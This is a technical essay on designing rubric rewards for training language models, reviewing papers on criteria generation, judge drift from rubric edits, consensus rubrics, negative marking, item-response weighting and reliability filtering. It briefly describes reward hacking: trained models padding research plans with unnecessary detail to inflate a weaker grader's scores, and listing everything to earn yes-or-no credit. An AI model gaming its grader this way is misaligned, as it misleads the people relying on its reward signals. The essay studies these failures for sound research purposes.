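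In one of the paper's examples, a prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards any mention of limewater turning milky. The paper suggests giving extra credit for adding that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so rewarding this statement would teach the model an error.

The method resembles constant comparison in grounded theory, but o3-mini returns only to the outputs, not to people, and itself judges which differences are good. If it compared a long tutoring reply with an earlier, focused one, it could add a criterion against explaining what the student already knows, or one that rewards the long reply's thoroughness. It also has to base each new criterion on one of the two replies, so it can't add one for something that neither contains.

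A tutoring team could return to the field by pausing training and showing students two replies to the same question, one from early in training and one from late. If students said the useful part was hard to find in the late reply, they would supply the missing criterion, and o3-mini could then help word it.

### Edits that pass validation

Teams also reword existing criteria, sometimes because their own standards have drifted. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that edits can pass standard benchmark validation and still shift a judge's preferences in a consistent direction, cutting accuracy by up to 27.9% in the domains where the judge was meant to work. That worst case comes from edits selected for the drift they caused, so most routine edits should reduce accuracy less.

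For example, suppose an analyst changes a criterion in the tutoring rubric from "leaves the final answer for the student to work out" to "does not state the final answer", because the new wording is easier to check. On ordinary homework questions, the judge picks the same replies as before. But if a student has finished a problem and asks whether x = 5 is right, the judge will penalize a chatbot for saying yes under the new wording.

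Suppose such requests make up 2% of a 1,000-pair validation set, and the judge's accuracy on them falls from 80% to 40%. Overall accuracy drops by 0.8 points, well within the margin of error of about 2.5 points. In a product that students use mainly to check their answers, accuracy would drop by almost 40 points.

*When Rubrics Backfire* also used the judges' choices as preference data for training other models. The bias carried over to those models and caused a lasting shift in their behaviour. Collecting more labels from the same judge wouldn't help, because its errors point in the same direction and don't cancel out. A team should therefore test the judge after each edit to the rubric, separately for every kind of request the product receives, including rare ones.

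### What experts thought of the criteria

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), a model extracted research goals from published papers, along with ten criteria for each goal. Qwen3-30B then learned to write research plans while a frozen copy of the original model graded them. Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan and preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons.

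The experts were lenient when they applied the criteria themselves. They often passed a criterion if the plan addressed it at all, so the original model's plans met 73.8% of the criteria and the trained model's met 79.8%. The model graders had to be stricter and could pass a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, on topics such as specificity and cost. By this standard, Claude 4 Sonnet passed only 24.1% of criteria when grading a set of model-written reference solutions. The gap is large, though the percentages aren't directly comparable because the plans were different. Kappa between a jury of three models and the experts' consensus was only 0.297.

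Strict grading can be useful in training, because a model learns nothing from replies that all pass. But the grader also has to apply the criteria correctly, or a team can write down the right criterion and still train the wrong behaviour. On feasibility, which included avoiding unnecessary steps, the experts preferred the trained model's plans only 36.4% of the time. The guidelines covered cost and effort, but the training grader rated the plans as improving on them while Claude rated them as getting worse.

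Goel and colleagues limited plans to 750 words because longer plans tend to satisfy more criteria. Even so, after about 120 training steps, the training grader's scores kept rising while scores from Claude began to diverge from them. The later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have led the weaker training grader to score them too highly. The team used the model from step 100.

In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) asked experts to judge only the criteria. Three models each proposed 20 to 30 criteria for a medical question, and a fourth model kept those that all three had proposed in some form. Each of two medical experts rated 99.3% of the resulting criteria as clinically relevant, compared with 86.8% and 86.0% of the criteria from a single model. The comparison covered 17 questions and 136 criteria from each method.

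Relevance is easier to achieve than completeness. If each of the three models independently had a 50% chance of proposing a given useful criterion, at least one would propose it 88% of the time, but all three would propose it only 13% of the time. The paper acknowledges that requiring unanimity can exclude useful criteria.

The training results suggest that the consensus rubrics left something out, although each version had only one training run. Training with these rubrics produced better medical scores than training with any single model's rubrics, but the score on an instruction-following test fell from 87.25 to 45.29. With single-model rubrics, that score stayed above 80. A judge, added later to compare replies with tied scores, brought it back up to 74.68.

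### What adding up criteria assumes

A weighted sum lets good points offset bad ones. If a reply is correct on two of three medical criteria and dangerously wrong on the third, a yes-or-no rubric with equal weights gives it 2/3. A reply that is correct on one and silent on the other two gets 1/3. *ConRub-Med* instead gives 1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content, so both replies score 1/3. This change raised the score on HealthBench's hard questions from 32.71 to 36.40.

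With a yes-or-no reward, a model can raise its score by mentioning everything that might count. The negative marks make this riskier, but marks earned elsewhere can still offset an error. To prevent that, a team needs a rule outside the sum of marks. Bansal's team multiplies its automatic search score by a factor that falls to 0.4 if a reworded question loses all the original's important words, so good search results can't fully compensate for changing the question. A tutoring team could similarly give zero to any reply with incorrect algebra.

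A sum also assumes that a criterion's points are the right measure of what meeting it says about a reply. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a method from educational testing. They treat each criterion like an exam question, where the probability of meeting criterion $j$ depends on the reply's overall quality $z$:

$$P(\text{criterion } j \text{ met}) = F\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

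$F$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which a reply has an even chance of meeting the criterion, and the discrimination $a_j$ controls how sharply that chance rises with quality. A small network estimates $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the prompt and the criterion's wording, and updates the estimates during training. The reward is the most likely value of $z$, given all the verdicts on a reply and the starting assumption that most replies are near average.

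If $F$ is the logistic curve, replies rank by the total discrimination of the criteria they meet. Suppose the tutoring rubric is part of a longer list, and "addresses the sticking point" has 3 points and a discrimination of 1, while "leaves the final answer" has 2 points and a discrimination of 2. A reply that meets only the first of these ranks higher by points than a reply that meets only the second, but lower by discrimination. Yazdani's team uses the normal curve instead, so difficulty also affects the ranking.

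The trained model met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained on ordinary points, and 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points more of the hard criteria in medicine and science. These results come from one training run per method. The main comparison counts every criterion equally, which puts a model trained to maximize weighted points at a slight disadvantage. There is little sign that discrimination itself matters much. The method's AUC for predicting one verdict from the others was 0.795, compared with 0.794 when every criterion had the same discrimination.

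The larger problem for interview-based criteria is that the method assumes they all measure one quality. In tutoring, a fuller explanation can leave the student less to do, so a response that does better on one criterion may do worse on another. A criterion whose scores don't rise and fall with the others will tend to get a low discrimination, even if teachers care about it most. A team still has to decide how important each criterion is, because the method only measures how informative it is.

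Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, deal with noise in the judge's verdicts. Their judge applies each criterion five times to each of 16 replies. If its verdicts on the same reply vary as much as its verdicts on different replies, the apparent differences between replies may be noise. The share of variation in the average verdict that reflects stable differences is

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\phi}{1+(K-1)\phi}$$

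where $K$ is the number of verdicts per reply and $\phi$ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same reply. With $\phi = 0.2$, the share is 0.20 for one verdict and 0.56 for five. The method drops a criterion from the reward for that group of replies if it isn't confident enough that the share is at least half. The remaining criteria keep their original weights relative to each other.

More than 40% of the criterion signals on HealthBench were unstable. Filtering them out raised the HealthBench score by 3.5 points for a small model and 4.6 for a larger one, averaged over three runs. Forcing the judge to choose its most likely output each time made it more consistent but lowered its agreement with experts by more than 15%.

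A judge may also be inconsistent because a criterion is vague, for example if it doesn't specify how much work a tutoring reply has to leave for the student. Dropping that criterion makes the reward more consistent but removes a requirement that students and teachers asked for. Yin and colleagues let a team protect chosen criteria from removal. The team could also use the list of dropped criteria to decide which ones to reword.

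### Counting interviewees

Weighting each criterion by the number of people who raised its theme confuses frequency with importance. The counts are already available from the coded interviews and seem less arbitrary than a guess, but they have other faults that matter in training.

The counts depend on who took part. If 12 students all complain that the chatbot gave away the answer and three parents all complain about pacing, the weights are 12 and 3. With three students and 12 parents making the same complaints, the weights are 3 and 12. An analyst who splits "gave away the answer" into two criteria and gives each the full count also doubles the chatbot's reward for the same behaviour.

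Correct algebra could also get a weight of zero if nobody mentions what the chatbot already gets right, as in the AutoLibra example. Training can then make the chatbot's algebra worse if that raises its score on other criteria. The interviews may have described the chatbot accurately when they took place, but training on the reward would change the chatbot.

A count is defensible in the narrow case where a team asks a representative sample of students the same direct question about a minor choice, such as whether they prefer bullet points or paragraphs. The count then estimates how many students each option would please. This is closer to a survey than to counting themes in open-ended interviews.

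For everything else, people's choices between replies are a better source of weights, especially if they force a trade-off, such as between a short reply with a small gap and a complete one that takes five minutes to read. Fine distinctions between weights may matter less than the team expects. When Gunjal's team removed the importance labels from its rubrics, the HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. But an average over 1,000 conversations can hide a rare, dangerous error.
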